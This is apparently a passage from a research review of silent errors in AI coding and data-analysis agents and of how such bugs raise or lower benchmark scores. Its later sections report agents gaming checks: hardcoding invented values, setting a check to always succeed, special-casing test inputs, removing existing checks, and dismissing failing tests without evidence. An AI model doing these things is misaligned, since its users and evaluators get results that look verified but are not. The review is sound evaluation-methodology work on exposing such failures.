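*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on recent models. It tested ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 73 programming tasks. Each task extends one software feature over 2 to 10 stages, and the agent builds each stage on its own earlier code. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent never learns the results.

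After a stage failed, agents did not notice the error in 94.9% of the later stages. This rate ranged from 90.2% to 99.0% across agents. Agents noticed the error in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was a bigger obstacle than repair. Three language models labeled the stages by majority vote, and the first author's labels matched theirs on 56 of 60 sampled stages.

The unnoticed errors often contributed to failures in later stages. Agents passed the hidden tests for a stage's new behaviour 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% when they had failed it. The gap remained large, at 72.6% against 29.0%, when Wang and colleagues controlled for task difficulty by comparing agents on the same stage of the same task. Differences in skill between the agents may explain some of the remaining gap. According to the labels, 72.9% of failed later stages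 were due at least partly to a defect from an earlier stage.

The simulated user in this test only hands over the next specification, so the 94.9% rate is for agents that nobody asked to recheck their earlier work. An agent told to retest its old code might find more.

### The same wrong answer in every run

Running a task several times exposes errors that vary between runs, but not a mistake the agent makes every time. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects. Mehta calls a task a "silent semantic failure" if the agent submits a patch (a set of code changes) in all five runs and none passes the project's tests. This happened on 33 tasks with Llama 4 Maverick, 19 with GPT-5, 7 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 4 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5's 19 tasks account for 95 of its 139 failed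 runs, or 68%.

The differences between models partly reflect how often they submit anything. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, so every task it never solved counts as a silent failure. Gemini submitted in only 70% of runs. On one task, it repeatedly read the same files until it hit the 250-step limit, which is an obvious failure.

An agent that fails a task five times may still be able to solve it. If it solves the task 20% of the time, it has a $0.8^5$, or about 33%, chance of failing five independent runs. But most tasks in this study ended with either zero or five successes, which suggests that chance explains only some of the repeated failures.

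This pattern limits how much repeated attempts help. GPT-5 succeeded in 44% of its runs. If it had a 44% chance on every task, its pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts) would be about 82%, but Mehta reports 58%. The extra attempts mostly went to tasks that GPT-5 already solved reliably or could not solve at all. Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right.

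In one of the repeated failures, the library Astropy converted a certain kind of array to another type whenever a user added one to a table. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but in all five runs Claude kept it and worked on a warning about future behaviour. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five times.

Wrong patches for the same task were less alike than Mehta's description of them as "nearly identical" suggests. For GPT-5's wrong patches, textual overlap averaged 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for patches from unrelated tasks. Similarity in meaning was 0.85, compared with 0.53. These figures fit a repeated misreading better than repeated text. However, unrelated patches are a weak comparison, because any two patches for the same bug are likely to touch the same file and use the same names. A better test would compare wrong patches with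 correct ones for the same bug.

Different models also failed on the same tasks. Seven tasks were silent failures for at least three of the four models, and eight went unsolved in every run of every model. The overlap Mehta reports for GPT-5 and Llama 4 implies about 17 shared failures, compared with the $19\times33/50$, or about 12.5, expected if their failures were unrelated. Mehta calls the shared tasks "interpretation traps", where the obvious reading of the bug report points away from the fix. A faulty test could produce the same pattern, so evaluators should inspect a task that every model fails before blaming the models.

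### What a passing self-written test is worth

Agents often stop when their own tests pass. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the agent's last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages. Of these stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. Of the stages that ended with a failing self-test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests.

Taking the previous stage into account does not make the self-test more useful. Among stages that followed a passed stage, 71.3% of those with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests, compared with 70.2% of all stages in that group. Among stages that followed a failed stage, the figures were 24.5% and 22.6%.

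Agents dismissed a failing test in 321 of 367 cases, saying the failure was unrelated to their changes or older than them. They had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 cases. Some of the dismissals were probably right, given how many of these stages passed the hidden tests, but the agents had little evidence for them.

A likely reason for the weak signal is that the same model writes the code and the test, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on correct human code and on wrong implementations. Suites by Anthropic's Fable 5 rejected only 13% of the wrong implementations (confidence interval 1% to 29%, from seven repositories), and only 56% of the suites accepted the correct code. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 84% of the wrong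 implementations, but only 42% accepted the correct code, so that model's failing tests were not reliable either.

A test can also pass because it checks too little. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) measured this with mutants, which are copies of a program with a deliberate fault. The agent with the highest pass rate produced a passing test in 82.8% of cases. The share of cases in which its test caught every mutant that the developers' own test caught was only 33.8%.

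Passing a project's existing tests seems to be a somewhat better sign that a patch is correct than passing a script the agent wrote itself. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B at the point when a test first passed. If the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, 72% of the patches were correct. If it had run only its own script, 60% were correct, though just 5% of the runs were in this group. Both figures are higher than the 52.7% from Wang and colleagues, whose tasks build on earlier and often faulty code.

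More testing does not necessarily help agents solve tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) found that agents ran their new tests an average of 6.45 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 on issues they solved, probably because they test more when they are stuck. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write a failing test before editing any code, its success rate stayed at 44%, but its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16.

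### Scripting slips and misread tasks

In many silent failures, the code does what the agent intended, but the agent misunderstood the task or the data. The studies only roughly separate these failures from scripting errors.

*CODA-BENCH* (2026), a data-analysis benchmark where agents have to find the right files among hundreds, gives the clearest breakdown of failures, based on 200 examined by hand. For GPT-5.5, 44.0% came from wrong analysis code, 33.0% from using the wrong files, 16.5% from misreading the question or the data, and 6.5% from crashes, timeouts and other runtime problems. The 44.0% is best read as an upper limit for scripting errors, because it also includes code that correctly carries out a bad analysis. For the weaker model Kimi K2.6, wrong files were the largest group, at 40.7%, and runtime problems made up 12.6%.

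Zhao and colleagues classified the decisive errors by cause. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent ignored, forgot or misread information that was available to it, with a range of 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and scaffold. The most common single cause was acting on an unchecked assumption (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%). In 8.8%, the agent chose a reasonable strategy and carried it out badly. Many scripting slips probably fall under unchecked assumptions, although this last category sounds closer to them. For example, when a script writes to the wrong folder, the agent has usually made a wrong assumption about where the script is running.

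Wang and colleagues examined 239 failed stages that did not directly follow another failed stage and in which the agent's tests had passed and covered every requirement. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and missed cases or partial implementations caused 24.3%. The first category combines two causes that would be most useful to separate. In 34 of 60 sampled failures, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong.

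Some other failures look more like slips. In 228 of 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests could not compile against the agent's code. About 140 of these, or 11% of all failed stages, came from missing names, wrong types or duplicate declarations. Of the missing names, 44.1% appeared in the specification for that stage. The agent received no error because the hidden tests ran only after it had finished.

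We can't derive a defensible percentage for scripting slips from these categories. Slips are probably more common in data analysis than in bug fixing, because one wrong filter or join can change the answer of an analysis, while the repeated bug-fixing failures that Mehta reports mostly look like misreadings.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The headline numbers answer different questions:

| Study | Models | What it measures | Result |
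|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | A normal-looking wrong result with a score of zero | 69.8% of zero-scored runs |
| Necula | Claude Sonnet 5 | A program that runs but gives a wrong answer | 20.7% to 64.8% of programs that ran |
| Mehta | Four models, three of them from 2025 | Failed runs on tasks with five submitted patches, all wrong | 16% to 80% of failed runs |
| Wang and colleagues | Ten models from 2026 | An earlier failure that the agent does not notice | 94.9% of stages after a failed stage |
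| Zhao and colleagues | Seven models from 2025 | The delay before a visible sign | First sign at about step 16 (median) |

The percentage of silent errors depends on the denominator, even within one study. Yan and colleagues found 405 silent errors, which were 69.8% of the zero-scored runs, 41.8% of the delivered results and 38.4% of all tasks.

Measuring silent errors as a share of failures can make a better system look worse. When Necula gave Claude Sonnet 5 only the question, the dataset's name and the output format, 46 of its 65 failures were silent (71%). With dataset descriptions, retries and error messages, all 21 of its failures were silent because no program crashed. The silent share rose even though the number of silent errors fell by more than half. Dividing silent errors by all attempts is a safer way to compare agents.

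None of these studies drew a representative sample of agent work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls Mehta's results "directional evidence" because they come from one author, 50 tasks and four models. The same caution applies to Yan and colleagues' audit of DS-STAR on three benchmarks.

Recent models make fewer errors, but they don't seem much better at noticing the ones they make. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages in the tests by Wang and colleagues, the best result of the ten agents. It still missed 95.2% of its earlier failures, about the same as the average. The results of its self-written tests were almost unrelated to whether its code passed the hidden tests. It passed the hidden tests in 68.6% of stages that ended with a passing self-test and 68.1% of those that ended with a failing one.

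The step counts from Zhao and colleagues are harder to apply to newer agents, which may do much more work in a single step. The study also left out runs that timed out or stopped abnormally. However, newer tests by Wang and colleagues give some support to its finding that failures begin early. In those tests, 36.2% of runs failed at the first stage and never fully recovered, 20.7% first failed at the second stage, and 13.2% first failed later.

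## How silent bugs lower a measured score

A silent bug lowers a score when it spoils an attempt that would otherwise have passed and the grader rejects the result. The size of the loss depends on the pass rate $p$ that the agent would have without the bug, the share $b$ of attempts in which the bug spoils the submission, and the chance $g$ that the grader accepts a spoiled submission. The share $b$ excludes attempts in which the agent fixes the bug before submitting.

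Out of $N$ attempts, $(1-b)N$ escape the bug and pass at the rate $p$. The other $bN$ attempts pass at the rate $g$. Adding the passes and dividing by $N$ gives the measured pass rate $s$:

$$s=(1-b)p+bg.$$

The loss is the difference between $p$ and $s$:

$$p-s=b(p-g).$$

So the score falls when $g$ is below $p$. (A very lenient grader can push $g$ above $p$, and then the bug raises the score.)

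Suppose an agent would pass 60% of attempts without the bug, the bug spoils 20% of attempts, and the grader rejects every spoiled attempt. The measured pass rate is $0.8\times0.6=0.48$, a drop of 12 percentage points, or 20% of the original score. When $g=0$, the relative loss always equals $b$, but the loss in points grows with the agent's bug-free pass rate. The same bug would lower a 90% pass rate by 18 points and a 10% pass rate by 2 points.

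Graders often accept some spoiled work. If they accept 30% of it ($g=0.3$), the agent in the example would score 0.54 instead of 0.48. A grader with a 10% tolerance would always accept the average from the loop that skipped the last 200 of 1,200 records, so $g$ is 1 for that bug and grader.

The formula assumes that the spoiled attempts would otherwise have passed as often as the rest. This is often doubtful. Hard tasks tend to need longer scripts, which have more places for a bug, and the agent might have failed many of those tasks anyway. If $p_1$ is the pass rate that the spoiled attempts would have had without the bug, the loss is

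$$p-s=b(p_1-g).$$

With $b=0.2$, $g=0$ and $p_1=0.3$, the loss is 6 points instead of 12. Since $p_1$ can't exceed 1, the loss can't exceed $b$. Yan and colleagues found silent errors on 38.4% of DS-STAR's tasks, so that agent would gain at most 38.4 points if it stopped making them. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because some of those runs would have failed for another reason.

### Bugs that strike at random and bugs that strike the same tasks

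The pass rate is the same however the spoiled attempts are spread over the tasks. It is 0.48 in the example whether the bug strikes a random fifth of all attempts or every attempt at the same fifth of tasks. The measures for repeated attempts do depend on the spread. If every task has a 60% chance of success without the bug, five attempts per task give these results:

| | Pass rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
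|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Bug strikes a random fifth of attempts | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Bug always strikes the same fifth of tasks | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.06 |

In the random case, each attempt passes with probability 0.48, so pass@5 is $1-0.52^5$ and pass^5 is $0.48^5$. The agent has five chances to avoid the bug, so pass@5 hardly changes. But pass^5 requires all five attempts to avoid it, so it is multiplied by $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. In the other case, a fifth of the tasks become impossible and the rest are unaffected, so both measures fall by exactly a fifth, to $0.8\times(1-0.4^5)$ and $0.8\times0.6^5$.

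Random bugs look even worse for reliability because real tasks differ in difficulty. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

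In a simplified version of that pattern, each attempt at a mixed task has a 50% chance of success. Without a bug, pass^5 is about 0.34, nearly all of it from the tasks that the agent always solves. If a bug makes a random fifth of attempts fail, the chance of five successes on each of those tasks drops from 1 to 0.33, and pass^5 for the whole set drops to 0.11. If the bug instead disables a fifth of the tasks of each kind, pass^5 is 0.28. An evaluator who saw only the 0.11 might conclude that the agent was erratic, even if the cause was a connection that dropped at random.

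The likely pattern of failures depends on the source of the bug. A wrong file name in a task's instructions appears in every attempt at that task. Dropped connections are closer to random, unless some tasks use the network more than others. Bugs in the agent's own scripts fall somewhere in between, since agents often misread a task the same way on every run, as Mehta found.

### How a bug can change the ranking of two agents

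Suppose agent A would pass 60% of attempts and agent B 50%, and the grader rejects all spoiled submissions. A bug spoils 25% of A's attempts and 5% of B's. The measured scores are

$$s_A=0.75\times0.60=0.45\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_B=0.95\times0.50=0.475.$$

The better agent now ranks second. If B's numbers stay the same, this happens whenever the bug spoils more than about 21% of A's attempts.

Whether the new ranking is wrong depends on whether the bug comes from the agent or the evaluator. If A keeps writing scripts with wrong paths, B does complete more of the tasks, and someone choosing between the two as they are should probably choose B. The 0.60 is still useful to a developer because it shows what A could gain from a fix. If the evaluator's scaffold garbles A's tool calls more often than B's, the ranking is a measurement error.

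A bug that affects both agents equally can't reverse their order in this model, but it makes the difference harder to detect. At $b=0.2$ and $g=0$, the scores are 0.48 and 0.40, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. The number of attempts needed to tell two scores apart grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting the smaller gap takes about 56% more attempts.

### A wrong file name and a missing connection in the joint testing exercise

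Most published estimates of how much a bug lowered a score are for bugs in the evaluator's own prompt or grader, probably because evaluators can fix those and compare the scores before and after. To estimate the effect of a bug in an agent's script, they would have to work out what the agent would have done without it.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by a network of government bodies that evaluate AI. In the cybersecurity tests, two openly released models, anonymised as Model E and Model F, attempted hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string called a flag. One of the two benchmarks, Intercode, has 79 of these puzzles, and each model attempted every one ten times, for 790 attempts per model.

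The instructions for task 79 told the agent to break an RSA encryption using two files, `public-key.txt` and `encrypt.txt`. The task author got the second file's name wrong; it was actually `encrypt.py`. According to Seah and colleagues, this mistake directly caused 4 of the 10 attempts at the task to fail. If all four would otherwise have passed, the bug lowered the model's score by 40 points on that task but only about 0.5 points overall.

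The mistake was visible to the agent. In the transcript that Seah and colleagues print, the shell reported that `encrypt.txt` did not exist, and a directory listing showed `encrypt.py` next to the public key. The agent could have opened `encrypt.py`, but it gave up after its attempt to factor one of the large numbers in the key timed out. The wrong filename plausibly kept it from reading how the encryption worked, but a more careful agent would have recovered, so the responsibility is shared.

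Task 7 is a clearer case of a fault in the environment. Both models failed it in all ten attempts. In the transcript Seah and colleagues examined, the agent tried to download a file, but the virtual machine could not resolve the website's name. The file opened normally in a web browser, so the task was intact. A task that always fails this way can lower each model's score by at most 1/79 of the score range, or 1.3 points.

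### What a 40% hit rate means

To find out how common such problems were, Seah and colleagues searched the Intercode transcripts for five phrases:

- "Internal Server Error"
- "Service unavailable"
- "Timeout"
- "Environment issue"
- "Tool or file access failure"

The full report gives hits in 40% of Model F's failed cases and 13% of Model E's, but adds "across all evaluation cases", so the denominator is unclear. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, gives 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. A case in the full report is one attempt at one task, so "tasks" in the summary probably means attempts.

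The other scores help to choose between the readings. Model F passed 56.5% of its Intercode attempts in the baseline runs, so it failed about 344 of 790. If the 40% refers to all 790 attempts, 316 failures had a hit, or 92% of all its failures, which is possible but seems unlikely. If the 40% refers only to failed attempts, about 137 had a hit, or 17% of all attempts. Model E passed 67.5%, so on the same reading its 13% is about 33 failed attempts, or 4% of all its attempts.

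Even on the second reading, the hits could change which model ranks higher. If every failure with a hit would have been a pass in a sound environment, Model F's score would rise from 56.5% to 73.9% and Model E's from 67.5% to 71.7%, putting F ahead. If the same share of these failures would have passed for both models, that share would have to exceed 83% for F to overtake E. If they would have passed only as often as each model's attempts in general, the scores would be about 66% for F and 70% for E, and E would stay ahead.

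A keyword hit is weak evidence that the environment caused a failure. A "timeout" may be the evaluator's fault, as when a service is broken, or the agent's, as when it starts a hopeless calculation such as factoring a huge number. The two models had the same tasks, yet the hit rate among F's failures was three times as high as among E's, which suggests that the models' own choices contributed to the hits.

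Longer transcripts are also more likely to contain one of the phrases, whatever caused the failure. An agent that is stuck for some other reason keeps trying different actions, and eventually one of them times out. Across both benchmarks, failed baseline runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. If each message had a 0.2% chance of containing one of the phrases, regardless of the run's outcome, the phrases would appear in 23% of runs with 133 messages and 5% of runs with 28, even if they never caused a failure.

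An attempt can also hit an environment error but fail for an unrelated reason. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks and Model E on 39, so a single failure on a task is often an ordinary failure that the error didn't cause. In the Terminal-Bench runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, visible error signals were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend first comparing how often a problem appears in successful and failed attempts, then computing a risk ratio (the success rate with the problem divided by the rate without it). They advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. For Intercode, the comparison should also be between attempts at the same task. A language model that scanned the baseline transcripts flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones.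 Perhaps hard tasks lead agents to look for help online, or perhaps some tasks were hard because they needed a connection that didn't exist. Comparing success rates between hard and easy tasks can't distinguish these explanations.

The search also misses cases. For the wrong file name, the shell printed "No such file or directory", which contains none of the five phrases. A strictly silent bug, such as a filter that matches nothing, leaves no message to search for. So the 40% could overestimate the failures caused by the environment, even though the search misses many of the bugs that did lower the score.

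### A deliberate fault with a small effect on the score

The joint exercise also tested the effect of environment faults. The evaluators removed either the shell tool or the Python tool from the scaffold but left the instructions unchanged, so the instructions still listed the tool as available. Python and the shell remained installed on the machine. Every attempt ran with this fault, but $b$ in the formula counts only the attempts whose submission the fault spoiled.

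Seah and colleagues describe the overall decline in success rates as slight. Model E lost the most when it had no shell tool. Both models usually worked around the fault, for example by running shell commands from inside a Python script. The faults mainly increased the effort the models needed. On Intercode, removing the Python tool raised token use 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

A fault that affects every attempt can still do little damage to the score if the agent can see it and work around it. The missing tool produced an error as soon as the model called it. A silent fault of the same size would probably lower the score more, because the agent would have no reason to look for a workaround, but the experiment didn't test this.

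Extra effort can also lower a score if the agent runs out of time or tokens. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when limits interrupt many attempts, small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy. In the joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no additional successes, so wasted tokens probably lowered these two models' scores very little. An agent that makes good use of a high limit would lose more points to a bug that wastes half its tokens.

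### CORE-Bench: a strict grader and a weak scaffold

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score on this benchmark rose from 42% to 95% because of two corrections, one to the scaffold and one to the grading. After the scaffold was changed to Claude Code, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% under automatic grading and 95.5% after manual grading, according to Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard that ran the test.

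The automatic score was 17.7 percentage points lower than the manual one. Kirgis and colleagues give the underestimation as 17%, which they trace to a 2025 post on X by Sayash Kapoor, one of the leaderboard's creators, but they do not specify whether this means percentage points or a relative difference. It is almost certainly in points, because subtracting a rounded 78% from 95% gives exactly 17. In relative terms, the automatic score was 18.5% below the manual one, or the manual score 22.8% above the automatic one, and neither figure rounds to 17.

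The leaderboard scores are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, of which the automatic grader accepted 35 and manual grading accepted 43. The automatic grader would then have wrongly rejected eight answers, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute to overly narrow accepted ranges for numeric answers. The bug was in the evaluator and the agent's work was already correct, so for these attempts $p_1=1$ and $g=0$, and the loss equals the share of attempts that the grader got wrong.

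A grader like this takes more points from strong agents than from weak ones. It rejected 18.5% of Opus 4.5's correct answers. If it rejected every agent's correct answers at that rate, an agent that solved 40% of the tasks would lose 7.4 points, while a perfect agent would lose 18.5 and score 81.5%. Agents would seem to have room to improve even when the grader's errors caused all the remaining failures. Princeton University declared CORE-Bench solved after the manual grading.

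Among the top three entries on the leaderboard's front page, only Opus 4.5 has a manual score, which is 95.5%. The next entry, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code, scored 62.2% under automatic grading. The fair comparison is with Opus 4.5's automatic score of 77.8%, because the same grader may have rejected correct answers from Sonnet as well. Even that gap may be inaccurate if the grader's mistakes affected the two models differently.

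The change of scaffold seems to account for most of the rest. It raised the score from 42% to 77.8%, a gain of about 36 points, while grading accounts for about 18. But this split depends on the order of the corrections. If the graders had first regraded the original 42% by hand, that score would probably have risen too, changing the gain from the new scaffold. Settling this would require a manually graded score with the old scaffold, which the leaderboard doesn't list.

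A scaffold can lower a model's score without having a bug. Princeton University's older scaffold, CORE-Agent, ran as intended and still produced a much lower score than Claude Code. Both CORE-Agent and the grader led to an underestimate of what Opus 4.5 can do, but only the grading needed correction to measure how well the model works inside CORE-Agent.

### HCAST: a 16% error in an unclear unit

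HCAST is a collection of software tasks that METR uses to test agents. Citing a 2025 METR post on X, Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in the scoring procedure caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%. The bug was the evaluator's, since it was in the scoring, but it is less clear what unit the 16% refers to.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve of the chance of success against task length and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon is measured in minutes, so if the 16% refers to the horizon, it must be a relative change. If the 16% refers to a pass rate, it could be either a relative change or a change in percentage points.

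The distinction matters because a small loss in pass rate can cause a larger relative loss in the horizon. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its chance of success on a task of length $t$ is then $1/(1+t/h)$, where $h$ is the true horizon. If a scoring bug fails a random share $b$ of attempts, the measured chance crosses 50% where

$$\frac{1-b}{1+t/h}=\frac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=h(1-2b).$$

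In this simplified case, the horizon shrinks by twice the share of spoiled attempts, so a bug that spoils 8% of attempts would make it 16% too short. METR's fitted curve would give a somewhat different number, especially if the bug affected only a few tasks of similar length.

A 16% error would be small compared with the other uncertainty in the estimate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists a horizon of 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 on the older set of tasks, with a confidence interval from 59 to 252 minutes. When METR ran the same tasks with different evaluation software, the estimate rose 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes. With intervals this wide, that rise could be mostly chance, and no one could have detected the scoring bug from the horizon alone.

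Scoring errors on METR's tasks affected more than one model's result. In January 2026, METR changed 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to game or the scoring function had errors. It also added 73 tasks. GPT-5's horizon then rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. These changes can't be attributed to the repairs alone, because the new tasks and random variation also contributed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

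Errors by the evaluator can also raise a score. A later mistake in METR's statistical model made recent agents look better than they were. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting it reduced those agents' time horizons by up to 20% in relative terms, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

### Missing Python packages

The research group Transluce raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by installing Python packages that were missing from the default set-up. Kirgis and colleagues put the gain at 10%, citing Transluce's *Introducing Docent* (2025), which announced a tool for reading transcripts. They don't say whether the 10% is in percentage points or relative to the original score. A pass rate of 50% would rise to 60% in the first case and 55% in the second, so the 10% can't be used in the loss formula without the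 scores before and after.

The missing packages were the evaluator's bug, but they affected the agent's scripts. A Python script that imports a missing package normally stops with an error, and an agent with internet access can often install the package and continue. Without access, it has to write the missing functions itself or find another method. In the joint exercise, transcripts with missing programs usually also showed failed internet access, which fits this explanation.

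A missing package can also lead to a silent bug. If the script catches the import error and switches to a simpler method, it may finish normally with a worse answer:

```python
try:
    from scipy.optimize import curve_fit
except ImportError:
    curve_fit = None

slope = curve_fit(line, x, y)[0][0] if curve_fit else 1.0
```

This example script sets the slope to 1.0, regardless of the data, when `scipy` is missing. The hardcoded fallback is the agent's bug, but it takes effect only because the evaluator didn't install `scipy`. Installing it would correct the score but leave the bug in the script.

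Transluce changed the environment and measured the result, which makes its evidence stronger in one respect than a keyword count. But agents' results vary from run to run, so such a comparison needs enough attempts before and after the change. With 100 independent attempts in each version and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so a 10-point gain could easily be chance. Running the same tasks several times in both versions would reduce that uncertainty and show whether the gain came from the tasks that needed the missing packages.

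## How silent bugs raise a measured score

A silent bug raises a score when the grader accepts spoiled submissions more often than the agent would have passed the same attempts with a working script. Suppose an agent would pass 60% of attempts without the bug, the bug spoils 20% of attempts, and the grader accepts 90% of the spoiled work. The formula for a lowered score still applies:

$$s=0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.9=0.66.$$

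The measured score is 6 points too high.

Silent bugs can raise the score even with a stricter grader. Agents often write fallback values after something has gone wrong, so many spoiled attempts would have failed anyway. If the agent would otherwise have passed only 10% of them and the grader accepts 30%, the score rises by $0.2\times(0.3-0.1)$, or 4 points.

Weak agents' scores rise the most. With the 90% grader and the same bug, an agent that would otherwise pass 20% of attempts gains 14 points, while one that would otherwise pass 95% loses 1. The gap between them shrinks from 75 points to 60.

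### Hardcoded answers that happen to match

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, 21,730 attempts in all, and used GPT-5 to search part of the transcripts for shortcuts. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes one of these attempts, in which DeepSeek V3 had to reproduce a paper's results from an R Markdown file, which mixes text with code in the statistics language R. Rendering such a file runs the code and inserts the results into the text. When rendering failed, the model answered with a hardcoded value. Kapoor and colleagues list what is probably the same attempt, in which the agent edited a file by hand and added values "taken from thin air".

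Neither account gives the agent's grade, so it is unclear whether this agent passed, but the case shows how one could pass without reproducing anything. To pass, an invented decimal number would have had to fall within CORE-Bench's accepted range, which was sometimes too narrow even for correct answers.

Questions with few possible answers are easier to guess. In another CORE-Bench attempt, o4-mini had to name the scheduling method that used the most energy and the one with the shortest wait, but it could not run the paper's simulations. It reasoned from how such methods usually behave, typed in "GOBI" and "ASC", and labeled them best guesses in a comment. If those two were the only candidates, coin flips would get both answers right 25% of the time. Using background knowledge to guess each answer with 80% accuracy would raise that to 64%.

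An incomplete comparison can also give the right answer. GPT-4.1 had to find which of three trading cards had lost the most value, but it found both the highest and lowest price for only two of them. It named the card that had lost more of those two, and that answer is correct unless the third card lost even more.

On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced several steps of a physics calculation with constants. Two of the changes looked like this:

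```python
# norm = np.trapz(np.array(u)**2, x)
norm = 1
# is_decreasing = all(...)
is_decreasing = True
```

The last line makes a check succeed for every input. Programmers often disable a step this way while debugging, so the model may have accidentally left the change in. Kapoor and colleagues don't list grades for these examples either. Every agent passed fewer than 10% of whole SciCode tasks, so hardcoded answers can't have added more than 10 points to any agent's task score.

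### Fallback values within the tolerance

Suppose a script adds up 2,000 invoices and counts each unreadable one as 0. If the unreadable invoices make up 3% of the correct total, a grader with a 5% tolerance still accepts the script's answer. Using the average readable invoice amount instead of 0 would probably cause a smaller error, which might be accepted even with a 1% tolerance.

Evaluators have good reason to widen tolerances, because strict graders reject correct answers. But rounding errors are usually much smaller than errors from fallback values. The answer 96.12, which CORE-Bench rejected, was about 0.005% below the expected number. A tolerance of 0.1% would have accepted it and still caught the 3% error in the invoices.

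When a language model grades answers, it may be unclear how large an error it will accept. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of an audit of ten benchmarks, gives an example from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. An agent had to find the duration of a route and answered "45 + 8 minutes", which is 53. The grader accepted this answer, although the correct one was 63.

### Scripts that work only on the tested cases

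A script with a hardcoded array size can pass its tests if they all use that size. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, filled its test arrays with random numbers but never changed their shape or memory layout. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that testing this way overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

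Varying the test inputs helps only if the correct output changes with them. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If all the test inputs are negative, a script that always returns 0 passes.

Projects' own tests can be too narrow as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 screening of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench. In 31.08% of them, the patch had only passed weak tests, and 32.67% involved leaked solutions. Removing the problem cases lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. Removing only the weak-test passes would have lowered it to about 8.6%. These figures cover a single agent and model, and a wrong patch can come from a misread bug report as easily as from a scripting mistake.

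*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 code-repair runs. In these cases, the patch passed its tests despite a security flaw, so it may be unsafe to use.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a few passing solutions that used special logic for test cases or removed existing checks.

### Empty answers and unchanged states

A script that does nothing can pass when the correct outcome is that nothing changes. τ-bench, the customer-service test, includes requests that the agent must refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that tries to change the ticket with a broken tool call passes, as does an agent that correctly refuses.

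Zhu and colleagues measured this effect with an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. A fault that disabled the GPT-4o agent in every attempt would therefore have raised its score by 3 percentage points. On the retail tasks, where only 6% of requests are impossible, the same fault would probably have lowered the score.

Some WebArena tasks have no answer, and the language model that graded them accepted an empty reply. If a script's filter matched nothing and the agent submitted the empty result, the agent passed without having established that no answer existed.

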